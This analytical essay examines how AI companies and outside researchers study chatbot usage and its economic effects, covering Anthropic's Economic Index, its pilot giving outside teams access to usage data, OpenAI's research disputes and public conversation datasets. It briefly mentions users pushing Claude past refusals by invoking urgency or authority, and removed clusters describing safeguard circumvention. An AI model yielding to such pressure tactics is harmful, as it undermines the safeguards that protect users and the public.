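Anthropic published three editions of its Economic Index in the first half of 2026. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) added measures of how complex a task is, how much Claude decides for itself, how often it succeeds, and whether people use it for work, education or personal reasons. The March edition drew on 1 million conversations from one week in February. Its main finding, according to PPC Land, was that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even on the same types of task.

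For the latest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) replaced one-week samples with continuous sampling. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. The researchers also sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common output, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%.

The June edition's most useful addition is a survey that Anthropic linked to people's use of Claude. It covers about 9,700 people and five to 20 sessions from each. About 10% of them thought they were likely or very likely to lose their job within a year. Respondents worried more about junior colleagues, and over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job above 60%.

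People who handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job security than people who worked alongside it, and just as likely to report learning more with AI. Anthropic warns that people may not notice their own skills eroding, so these answers don't rule out skill loss. The respondents are also unusual in that around 30% work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% are women.

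Some of Anthropic's other economic research has less cheerful results. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. By August, Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy in 2030. In its fastest-growing scenarios, society becomes far richer, but the wages and job prospects of knowledge workers suffer.

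OpenAI's best-known study came out in 2025. The company's economists worked with David Deming of Harvard to analyse 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. More than three quarters of the conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, from the United Nations University, reports that in the same study people asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, wanted ChatGPT to do a task in 40%, and expressed themselves in 11%. Over the study period, writing fell from 36% to 24% of use, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%.

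The study used a data clean room that released results only for groups of at least 100 users. This makes it hard to learn anything about one person, but it also hides small groups. If a sample included 60 court reporters, the researchers would get no separate results for them. OpenAI has since started publishing regular statistics. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026.

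In a Microsoft study, Daepp and Slaughter examined how people in different countries used Copilot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users from each country and up to 20 conversations from each user, for a total of 686,722 conversations. They used categories from research on how people spend their time rather than O*NET, and these categories also cover schoolwork, housework and leisure.

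Schooling was the main use for most people in two thirds of countries. It was more common in poorer countries (its correlation with national income was −0.64), while leisure use was more common in richer ones (0.69). The researchers deleted the conversations after labelling them, which protects users but prevents anyone from checking the labels or using the same data to study other questions.

### What the reports leave out

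Each study leaves out some people or some kinds of use.

| Study | Main data | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Continuous sample of conversations, with a linked survey | Businesses that reach Claude's programming interface through another company; survey respondents with fewer than five sessions |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 1.5 million conversations | Business accounts |
| Daepp and Slaughter | 686,722 conversations | People with fewer than five conversations; countries with fewer than 50 users |

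Most of these exclusions have an obvious reason, such as privacy or too little data, but some missing topics are harder to explain. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) point out in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that recent OpenAI and Anthropic usage reports don't mention erotic content. They think this gives people reason to doubt what the companies disclose.

Gupta and colleagues also compared the reports with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for sharing their chats. They classified 573,453 WildChat conversations in English and found that 10% were sexually explicit.

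That 10% is a poor estimate for ChatGPT as a whole. WildChat didn't require an account, which may have attracted people who didn't want their names linked to what they wrote. Also, 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and counting only one conversation per user cuts fiction from 34% of the total to 7.1%. But even if only 1% of ChatGPT conversations were erotic, OpenAI's sample of 1.5 million would contain about 15,000 of them, so small numbers would not justify leaving them out.

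The companies can fairly reply that a study of work excludes other uses by design. O*NET describes jobs, so a study based on it leaves out bedtime stories as well as private erotica. An economist who wants to know which occupations use AI has no reason to count either.

This reply works well for studies that cover only work, but OpenAI's 2025 study covered all use of consumer accounts. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that more than 70% of this use was unrelated to work. Anthropic's June report also describes fanfiction, recipes and emotional support. Its main text even mentions that requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m., but doesn't mention erotic content.

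Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may have put erotic conversations into a broader category, such as content creation. The totals would then be accurate but would hide a use that could embarrass the company. Nobody has shown that either company did this on purpose, and an economist may have found the subject irrelevant. The omission is therefore weak evidence of avoidance, but it shows that a report can describe millions of conversations and still leave out a common use.

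Politics gets little attention in the June report too. Its main text has a chart of tax questions around the American filing deadline but no estimate of how often people discuss politics with Claude. Zu found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. Most of it was practical, such as requests for information or help drafting text. An AI company could produce a better estimate, because people who share their chats publicly may not be typical users.

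The larger gap in this research is what happens to people afterwards. Anthropic asked users whether they expected to lose their jobs, but it would learn more by asking the same people a year later whether they had. It could then compare people in the same occupation who delegated a lot to Claude with those who delegated little. This wouldn't prove that delegation caused anyone to lose a job, since people choose how to use Claude, but it would be better evidence than their expectations. Companies have gone further in their separate studies of emotional reliance.

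### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Tom Cunningham, an economist who co-wrote the 2025 ChatGPT study, left OpenAI that September. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarizes a December Wired article.

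Four unnamed people told Wired that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. They said this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Some of Wired's sources suggested that the company preferred to promote good news, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

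OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Aaron Chatterji as its first chief economist in 2024, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But he added that the company was more than a research institution because it puts AI into the world, and so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes".

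Kwon's argument is reasonable as a view of the company's duties but, like the risk of lawsuits, it favours research on problems the company can fix. OpenAI can improve a model that gives bad tax advice, but it has no fix to announce if ChatGPT is putting translators out of work.

The accusation is hard to check. Cunningham is named and worked on the research, which makes his account stronger than most anonymous complaints. But the public knows of his message only through the press, and the published accounts don't identify any paper that OpenAI blocked.

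The Independent reports that OpenAI's blog post about the 2025 study claimed the results showed that "access to AI should be treated as a basic right". A count of what people ask a chatbot can show that many people find ChatGPT useful, but it can't show that access should be a right, which is a political question. OpenAI used its published research for advocacy, though that doesn't mean the research itself was biased.

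OpenAI's 2025 study reported that about 80% of early ChatGPT users had typically masculine names, but that the gap had since closed. Anonymous sources later told Jasmine Sun that OpenAI had sidelined an internal study of the gender gap in ChatGPT use. If Sun's sources are right, OpenAI may have been willing to publish on gender when the results were flattering, but we would need to know what the sidelined study found. Anthropic's June report includes less flattering results. Women's share of automated sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, even after the researchers accounted for occupation.

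Since the dispute, OpenAI has published research on job losses. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorts more than 900 occupations by whether AI can do much of the work, whether the job still needs a person, and whether lower prices would create enough extra demand to keep people employed. Richmond put 18% of US jobs at higher risk of automation in the short term. Another 24% are in occupations that will still need people but may employ fewer of them, 12% are in occupations that could grow because of AI, and 46% are in occupations likely to see less change.

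Richmond then compared these groups with work-related use of ChatGPT. For example, if scheduling took up 2% of working hours in the US but 4% of work-related ChatGPT use, its share of use would be twice its share of working time. In the jobs at higher risk of automation, people used ChatGPT about three times as much as in jobs facing less immediate pressure.

This finding is unwelcome for OpenAI, so its publication counts against the claim that the company won't publish on displacement. But the share of jobs described as at risk depends on which categories are counted. Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* presented the report as pushback against gloomier forecasts and said that "just 18%" of jobs were at relatively higher risk. Adding the jobs in occupations that may shrink brings the share to 42%. Richmond stresses that the categories are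 not forecasts of job losses, so neither figure is an estimate of how many people will lose their jobs.

Chatterji has continued to argue that fears of mass unemployment are exaggerated. At a European Central Bank forum in June 2026, he said that jobs data contradicted them, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears*. He may be right, but as chief economist of a company that sells AI, he would have a reason to say so even if he were wrong. It therefore matters whether researchers on his team can publish the opposite view.

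That same month, OpenAI (2026) invited outside economists to propose joint projects. Its list of questions includes displacement, hiring and who is not benefiting from AI, so the company was at least willing to ask about bad outcomes. Researchers control their study design and analysis, but they must coordinate publication through OpenAI's review process. The invitation therefore addresses the complaint about topics better than the complaint about publication.

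### Where the companies' advantage lies

This research is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that companies leave economics to others, even if comparative advantage once kept them out of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have hired economists, published repeatedly, and studied AI's effect on jobs, one of the largest societal questions about AI.

The companies' advantage is clearest where a study needs usage data. Only Anthropic could link 9,700 survey answers to what the same people did with Claude, and only Microsoft could sample Copilot users from 227 countries and territories. The companies can find the other skills elsewhere, and can bring in an economist for a single project. Deming works at Harvard, and Slaughter is at the University of Washington. To collect a million ChatGPT conversations, an outside economist would need either the company's help or a great many volunteers.

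However, the companies also do economic research that outsiders could do. University economists could build a model of the US economy in 2030 or interview managers at 58 businesses, although Anthropic's customer list probably makes the interviews easier to arrange. For much of the OpenAI jobs report, Richmond used public descriptions of occupations and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each job needs a person and how demand would respond to lower prices. Anyone who can pay to use the model could try the same. Only the comparison with ChatGPT use required OpenAI's records.

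Companies that specialized strictly by comparative advantage would probably leave such work to universities and spend the money on studies that need their data. AI companies may have other reasons to do it, such as advising governments or planning their own business. Economic research can also help sales. A finding that customers are hiring fewer people may alarm legislators, but other businesses may also take it as a sign that Claude can save them money.

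For that reason, publishing research on job losses is weaker evidence against avoidance than it appears. Such research may even help a company politically. eWeek reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would favour it. Whether or not he is right, a gloomy forecast about the whole economy doesn't blame one company's product.

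Evidence that Claude's heaviest users were losing their skills would be more damaging, because it would give customers a reason to use the product less. Anthropic could look for it by testing some of its survey respondents on their own work without Claude, and again a year later. An outside researcher could run the same tests, but would need Anthropic's help to know how much of their work the respondents had actually handed over to Claude.

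## Studying company usage data with permission

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams write their own research questions, which it then ran on its records of how people use Claude. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by outsiders.

The pilot tests the inseparability position. If outsiders can study conversations that a company keeps on its own servers, the two sides can divide the work, with the company supplying the records and a university supplying the questions and the analysis.

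### How the pilot worked

The teams came from Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic says it chose them for expertise it lacked, but also because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with the problems of a pilot. That is a sensible way to start, but it means the pilot can't show how the company would treat researchers it doesn't know or hostile critics. This is why Harrington and Vermeulen wanted an independent body to run such programmes.

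The teams used Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio. A researcher writes a set of questions, and Claude answers each one for every conversation in a sample. Some questions have a fixed set of possible answers, which the tool counts. Others are open-ended, such as "what task is the user working on?" For these, the tool groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and the researchers see only descriptions, counts and percentages.

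Each study went through the following steps.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Propose the research questions | Outside team |
| Put the questions into a form the tool can run | Outside team and Anthropic |
| Try them on WildChat, the public collection of conversations | Anthropic ran the trial, and the team checked the results |
| Review the final questions for legal and privacy problems | Anthropic |
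| Sample about 250,000 conversations and run the questions | Anthropic |
| Read every cluster and remove or redact some | Anthropic |
| Analyse the results and write a first draft, in about 60 days | Outside team |
| Check the draft for accuracy | Anthropic |

The partnerships began in February 2026, the conversations studied were from April and May, and Anthropic announced the first results on 26 August. The outside teams decided the questions and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled most of the work in between.

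The teams also had to decide on their questions before they saw any results from Claude's users. If a team found that many conversations were about debt and wanted to know how many of those people were considering bankruptcy, it would need another run and another round of reviews. Researchers who hold their own data can check right away.

Anthropic's agreements with the teams let it review their work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The teams were otherwise free to publish, even if the findings were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic says it asked the teams to correct some of their descriptions of the tool.

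A company could apply the confidentiality ground more broadly than any other. In a separate project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had a legitimate concern about helping competitors, but the redactions mean that readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The usage pilot raised fewer such problems because the teams received only aggregate data.

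### What Anthropic left out

All three samples came from people on Anthropic's free and individual paid plans, so they left out business customers. METR's sample, from the coding assistant Claude Code, was further limited to people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

Anthropic staff then read the results and removed or redacted some of the open-ended clusters.

| Team | Source of conversations | Clusters removed or redacted | Share of conversations affected |
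|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33%, not counting one question removed entirely | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

According to Anthropic, the removed material described how users had got around Claude's safeguards, and the company shared most of what it found about those users' aims. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, by the Stanford team (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), instead describes the removed conversations as those that broke Anthropic's usage policies.

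If Anthropic removed only the methods, a researcher could still use the data to study attempted fraud, but most attempted fraud would be missing if Anthropic removed every conversation that broke the rules. The Stanford results include a cluster of users who invoked urgency or authority to push Claude past a refusal, which suggests that Anthropic didn't remove all conversations of this kind.

Anthropic also removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions, because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters. Its account of the pilot doesn't include the question. The decision may well have been right, but Oxford couldn't check it by reading the conversations, and the public can't judge whether the results were misleading or merely awkward. Anthropic could have released them with a warning.

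The most important limit is that Anthropic advises researchers not to use open-ended clusters to estimate how common different harms are. Its instructions for naming clusters slightly favour descriptions of harmful behaviour, so that the tool misses fewer real problems. Claude also tends to exaggerate minor problems. For example, ordinary help with a legal question might get the label "uncredentialed legal advice".

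Cluster sizes are unreliable too. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and the tool puts each conversation into only one, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. When Anthropic first tested the tool, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their cluster's description. That test covered only conversation topics, and Anthropic did not test how well Claude judges its own behaviour or a user's emotions.

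This advice is sound, but it leaves outsiders without the numbers that critics of AI companies most want. A researcher can still count a harm by asking a question with fixed answers, one of which is "nothing notable". The researcher has to think of the harm in advance, though, and Nicholas wanted access to logs partly to find harms that nobody expected. A team could run one study to discover a harm and another to count it, but the pilot gave each team only one full run.

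### The privacy audit

Before publishing the data, Anthropic asked specialists at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab to try to identify people in it. They had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more if needed.

Anthropic based its definition of a successful attack on three criteria from draft European guidelines on anonymous data. An attacker succeeded by picking out one person's record, matching it to information held elsewhere, or inferring something meaningful about an individual. Anthropic assumed a competent attacker with access to public records, social media and the most capable AI models. The attacker could succeed without naming anyone, by narrowing a sensitive fact down to a small enough group of real people.

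The specialists didn't identify anyone and found no breach of these rules. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

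The audit is good evidence that someone with only the published tables can't identify users. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who plants conversations in advance, hoping the tool will group them with a particular person's. Anthropic considered such an attack and judged it impractical, because the attacker wouldn't know the dates or the questions and most planted conversations would never enter the sample. The specialists received finished data, so they couldn't try the attack themselves. Annamalai and colleagues warned that summaries can leak personal facts, and that warning therefore still applies to the tool in general.

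Raising the minimum will also make the data less useful. Suppose the tool drops clusters with fewer than 100 people, and a dangerous use occurs once in every 5,000 conversations, each time with a different person. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 50 cases, so the tool would drop the cluster. Anthropic could compensate with larger samples, but they would cost more to run.

### What the three teams found

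Only Stanford's team has published a full paper. Shao and colleagues asked 17 questions about 249,834 conversations held between 25 April and 9 May 2026. One question was how much was at stake in the task. Claude judged this by whether a mistake could be undone, who would see the work and how much damage an error could do. Of the conversations with a task to rate, Claude rated 44% as consequential and another 12% as high-stakes. Consequential usually meant that the task affected other people or was hard to undo. In legal and financial guidance, about 24% were high-stakes.

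Anthropic's summary restates this as a claim that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks. The share of all conversations is about 37%, because the 56% excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task to rate. The paper's abstract similarly puts active teaching by the AI at 67% of conversations, but the 117,544 conversations with teaching are 47% of the total.

People directed the work in 72% of conversations, while Claude worked mostly or entirely alone in 18%. That share was 59% for making presentations and 5% for personal medical guidance. Shao and colleagues conclude that the workforce is, on the whole, actively engaging with AI rather than deferring to it.

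The sample of chatbot conversations doesn't support a conclusion about the workforce. It includes homework and health questions, and it leaves out business plans, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. People use the last two to hand over longer jobs, including whole projects, so the sample probably understates how much work people delegate.

Some of the results are unflattering to Claude. About half of the conversations contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down. The model alone caused 39% of it, the user alone 19%, and a combination of the two 42%. Invented facts accounted for 8.3% of the friction, or about 4% of all conversations. The true rate may be higher, since a false statement that nobody notices may not slow anyone down.

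Shao and colleagues couldn't always tell what their numbers meant because they didn't have the conversations. People substantially reworked Claude's output in 60% of consequential tasks but only 52% of high-stakes ones, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. The researchers interpret this in one part of the paper as closer scrutiny before people rely on the answer, but they warn in the conclusion that human oversight may weaken where it is most needed. Reading a few dozen of the high-stakes conversations might have shown which interpretation was right.

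The researchers also had little opportunity to check Claude's labels. For each question, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with a Claude model's. At first, only 56% of the labels matched, so the researchers rewrote the instructions until all of them did.

A perfect score on ten conversations is weak evidence of accuracy. If Claude were right only 74% of the time, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting ten new conversations right. The evidence is even weaker here because the researchers had already used these ten to improve the instructions. A further trial on 10,000 WildChat conversations measured how widely Claude spread its answers across the categories. It can reveal a question that gets the same answer for every conversation, but random labels would also do well on this measure.

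In Oxford's early results, people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. The patterns among users' absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled those in a separate study of web browsing.

We can't tell from this whether Claude's warmth makes people happier or whether Claude responds warmly to people who are already cheerful. Also, Claude judged both its own behaviour and the person's feelings from the same text, so if it tends to interpret friendly exchanges as happy ones, it will find a link between warmth and happiness even if none exists.

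METR is studying how much time coding agents save. Its basic measure, described in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), is the estimated time a task would take without AI divided by the estimated time with it. A task that would take six hours without Claude and takes two with it has a time savings factor of 3. METR's sample covers the weeks before and after the release of a new Claude model, and the early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time than older ones.

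The method depends on Claude's guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. METR compared such guesses with known times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. But if Claude always guessed twice the true time, its guesses would correlate perfectly with the real times and the factor of 3 would still become 6. A comparison between two models would still hold, because both factors would double. The comparison would be less reliable if developers gave the newer model different kinds of tasks and Claude overestimated the times for those tasks by more.

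In early December 2026, more than three months after the announcement, Anthropic's page still listed the Oxford and METR write-ups as unfinished. Their results are available only as a few sentences in Anthropic's own summary, so outsiders can't yet check the analysis behind them. Outsiders can work with the data, though, because Anthropic has published the same outputs it gave the three teams.

None of the studies could show what happens to people after months of using Claude, because each took a random sample from one short period. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider the privacy risks if it supported research that followed people over time. Researchers with this kind of access therefore can't measure whether people lose skills, a risk the Stanford team raises.

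### Why the pilot was slow and expensive

Anthropic says the pilot was slow by AI company standards and took a lot of resources, and that both make it hard to expand. Most of the work came from the safeguards. Lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the questions, Anthropic's researchers helped with each design, and staff read every cluster before release. Stanford's results alone contained 891 clusters.

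Some of this work won't need to be repeated in full. Anthropic has already written the guide for researchers, the collaboration agreements and the rules for testing privacy, and new teams could use them too. But its staff have to read clusters and review questions for each new study. Anthropic hasn't said how many hours they spent, so we can't compare the time it takes to give outsiders access with the time Anthropic would need to do the same studies itself.

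That comparison would show whether sharing is the efficient choice. In the invented example of the company and the university, sharing logs was worthwhile if it meant giving up fewer than the 3.5 alignment results the company would otherwise lose. If supporting an outside study takes staff almost as much time as doing it themselves, the company saves little by leaving the work to a university, and the main benefit is independence.

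Anthropic's own researchers also get more from the same tool. They can revise a question many times over several weeks, whereas an outside team would need another privacy review for each new set of results. The trials on WildChat were meant to solve this, but some questions that worked well on its more casual conversations produced misleading categories on the real data.

Employees can also check their results against other records. For a study of Claude Code, Anthropic's researchers compared Claude's labels with data that the software logs automatically, such as whether any lines of code changed. The logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that Claude had labelled as creating or modifying code. Stanford's team had no comparable check on its sample. Even outsiders with permission are therefore at a disadvantage because of their access to data, rather than their skill.

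METR's proposal overlapped with Anthropic's own research on coding agents, but Anthropic found the overlap valuable because it let another group examine similar data and reach its own conclusions. This is a reason to tolerate some duplication. Anthropic also says its partners pursued research it wouldn't have thought to design, which is a reason to let outsiders choose the questions.

A company could let a few vetted researchers read a small random sample of conversations on its premises, under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers could find badly worded questions in a day. Users would lose some privacy, so the company would probably need their consent. Anthropic hasn't proposed this, but it has published a form for researchers interested in access and says it is still deciding whether it can run more studies.

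### What other companies offer

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of what companies disclose. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess how 13 AI developers document the effects of their models. According to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the 13 include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta but not Elon Musk's xAI.

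The leading companies made "significant" progress on sharing usage information, which can include data on inputs, outputs, and where people use a model. They made only "moderate" progress on enabling and sharing research about effects on society. It is unclear how far the other companies lag, because the report's summary rates their progress on usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

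Partnership on AI also has ties to the industry. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Facebook (now Meta) helped found it in 2016, and it has since assessed all five. Its ratings could be generous for that reason, though its main conclusion is critical. It says the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but not how common harms and serious incidents are.

The pattern of topics somewhat supports the avoidance argument. Partnership on AI found that developers warn about risks to entry-level workers but haven't published research on the abuse of workers or on how they source labour. Developers should know more than outsiders about the people they and their contractors hire, so a lack of data is a poor explanation for this gap. A study of a company's own contractors could also lead to lawsuits, unlike a forecast about junior hiring.

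Other gaps have simpler causes. A company can see how people use a chatbot it runs, but not what they do with models they download, which include many of Meta's. The law also affects what developers report. American law requires them to report sexual abuse material involving children once they know about it, and they do, but the public doesn't know how common most other misuse is.

The assessment came out in April 2026, before Anthropic announced its pilot and before OpenAI invited outside economists to propose joint projects. OpenAI's projects could go further than the pilot in some ways, because economists and employees would work together and could adjust their questions as they went. But Anthropic's four grounds for review set clearer limits on what the company may object to than OpenAI's publication review does. OpenAI's regular usage statistics are easier for outsiders to get, but OpenAI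 decides what to count.

Microsoft's study of Copilot had an outside co-author, but it was joint research on questions Microsoft helped choose. If Anthropic is right that its pilot was the first of its kind, none of Microsoft, Google, Meta or xAI had opened its usage data to independent public studies by August 2026.

xAI appears to disclose least in general. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they reveal about their models, it tied for last place with 14 points, while IBM came first with 95. The index measures transparency as a whole rather than access to usage data, so a high score doesn't mean that outsiders can study a company's users. Its authors suspect that major companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

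For most companies, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to publish. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Stanford computer scientist Anka Reuel told Guo that there was "no independent source to corroborate" the companies' reports. Anthropic's pilot only partly addresses this complaint, because outsiders wrote the questions but Anthropic drew the sample, ran the tool and decided what to remove.

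### What happened with social media

Academics made a similar arrangement with Facebook in 2018, when Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One, through which researchers could apply to study the company's data. Foundations paid for the research, the Social Science Research Council organized the review of proposals, and Facebook had no right to approve findings before publication. As designed, this gave researchers more independence than Anthropic's pilot, in which the company chose the teams and paid to run their questions.

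Facebook had trouble providing the data it had promised while protecting users' privacy, and in 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw. The main dataset, which covered about 38 million web links that people had shared, came out in February 2020, almost two years after the launch. To protect users, Facebook had added random noise to the figures, which made small effects harder to detect.

In 2021, Facebook admitted that the dataset, which researchers had been using for more than a year, left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings weren't clear from their activity. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. Outsiders who receive only totals can find this kind of mistake only if they have something to compare the totals with. The same would be true of an error in how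 Anthropic draws its samples.

The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election studies gave academics much more access. Meta worked with 17 outside researchers, who took no money from the company and had the final say over the papers' content. With users' consent, the teams changed what some people saw for about three months around the American presidential election. For example, some people got posts in chronological order instead of the order Meta's algorithm chose. The first papers, published in 2023, found that such changes affected what people saw and how long they spent on the platforms but had little measurable effect on their political attitudes.

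No outsider could have run those experiments without Meta. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who followed the project as an independent observer, thought the research was trustworthy. But in a 2023 article in Science, he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and argued that it shouldn't be a model for future work. Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew what the company had collected, so the academics depended on them even to learn which questions they could ask.

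Anthropic's partners were in a similar position. The company gave them a guide to what Anthropic Insights could do, but an outsider doesn't know what other records exist or which of them would support a better study. A company can mislead researchers by not mentioning a useful dataset, even if it never refuses a request. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this.

The company also controls the product that outsiders are studying. In 2024, another group of researchers pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm during one of the election experiments to reduce misinformation. The algorithm may therefore have looked better compared with a chronological feed than it normally would have. AI companies update their models often, so a study of a chatbot can go out of date, or mix two versions, unless the company tells researchers exactly what changed and when.

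Many journalists and researchers relied on CrowdTangle, which Facebook had bought in 2016, to see which public posts were spreading. Meta closed it in August 2024, less than three months before an American presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes some data that CrowdTangle lacked, but researchers must apply for access, and most news organizations aren't eligible.

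The closure most hurt work that needed continuous data, such as tracking a rumour from week to week. Ending a programme would also stop a ten-year study of how chatbots change people's work, though a single study can survive it. Researchers can keep using the data Anthropic has already published from its pilot, whatever it decides next, but they will need its permission again for data on how people use Claude in 2027.

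## Studying AI use without the companies' permission

Researchers have collected millions of chatbot conversations without asking an AI company for them. Some offer a free chatbot to people who let them record the conversations. Others copy conversations that people have posted online, or ask users to hand over their own histories, sometimes for pay. No company chooses the questions or reads the results before publication. However, these methods only reach people who are willing to share their conversations, and these people may use AI differently from everyone else.

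If such collections are good enough, universities can use their own data to study how people use AI, and the inseparability position is too strong. WildChat comes from a free chatbot. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses conversations gathered from public links, and *How People Use ChatGPT* analyses donated histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) uses a paid panel, while Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* reports on a much larger panel of volunteers.

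| Collection | Conversations | People | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, later release | More than 3 million | Anonymous | April 2023 to July 2025 |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | Mostly unknown | April 2023 to October 2025 |
| Histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan | 202,590 | 1,252 | December 2022 to February 2026 |
| Paid US panel | About 395,000 | 2,626 | July to October 2025 |
| Rutgers panel | 3.4 million | 65,689 adults | July 2025 to June 2026 |

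### Free chatbots and shared links

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI put the WildChat chatbot on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They recorded each conversation's text, time and model, along with the user's country. Anyone can download the collection, so one team can reread the conversations behind another team's figures. Nobody outside Anthropic can do that with the data from its pilot, although the company used WildChat for the trial runs.

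The people who found this chatbot may not be typical users. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) classified most of WildChat's 37,845 Australian conversations as work-related, while OpenAI's figure for consumer accounts worldwide is under 30%. Australians may use ChatGPT more for work. The gap may also arise because the chatbot was on a site for developers, which attracts technical users. Ma and colleagues counted academic tasks as work too, so a student's essay could be classified as work-related.

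WildChat is also getting old. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses the first release, which contains just over a million conversations, mostly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and ends in May 2024. Even the later release stops in July 2025, so it provides little evidence about how people use the AI agents of late 2026.

LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, has a million conversations from 2023. Most of its users were trying out and comparing models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that explicit prompts and adversarial ones, which try to make a model misbehave, tend to come early in these sessions. People who are testing a model may attack it more often than other users, so the collection is better for studying how people attack models than for measuring how often they do it.

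Yan and colleagues built ShareChat by searching the Internet Archive for the web addresses that chatbots create when someone shares a conversation. The conversations come from the real products, with features such as source citations, and the users weren't writing for researchers, but they did choose what to share. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. This may be because people would rather share a clever answer than an embarrassing one, but the two groups of users may also differ in other ways.

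ShareChat covers five chatbots unevenly. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of the conversations, while Claude accounts for only 946 conversations. When *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) combined ShareChat with WildChat, it left Claude out because the data had an incompatible format. Any difference the paper finds between the two collections could come from how researchers gathered them, where the users lived or which models they used.

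Studying shared conversations also raises a question of consent. WildChat's users agreed to let researchers publish their conversations, but someone who sends a friend a link to a conversation hasn't agreed to take part in a study. Yan and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and removed names and contact details, though a distinctive story can still identify its author.

### Donated histories and panels

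ChatGPT users can download their whole history, and European law gives people a right to their data. Users can then donate their history to researchers. Unless the donor deleted some conversations first, it includes the dull and embarrassing ones as well as those the donor would choose to post. Researchers can also use it to follow one person for years, which none of the studies in Anthropic's pilot could do.

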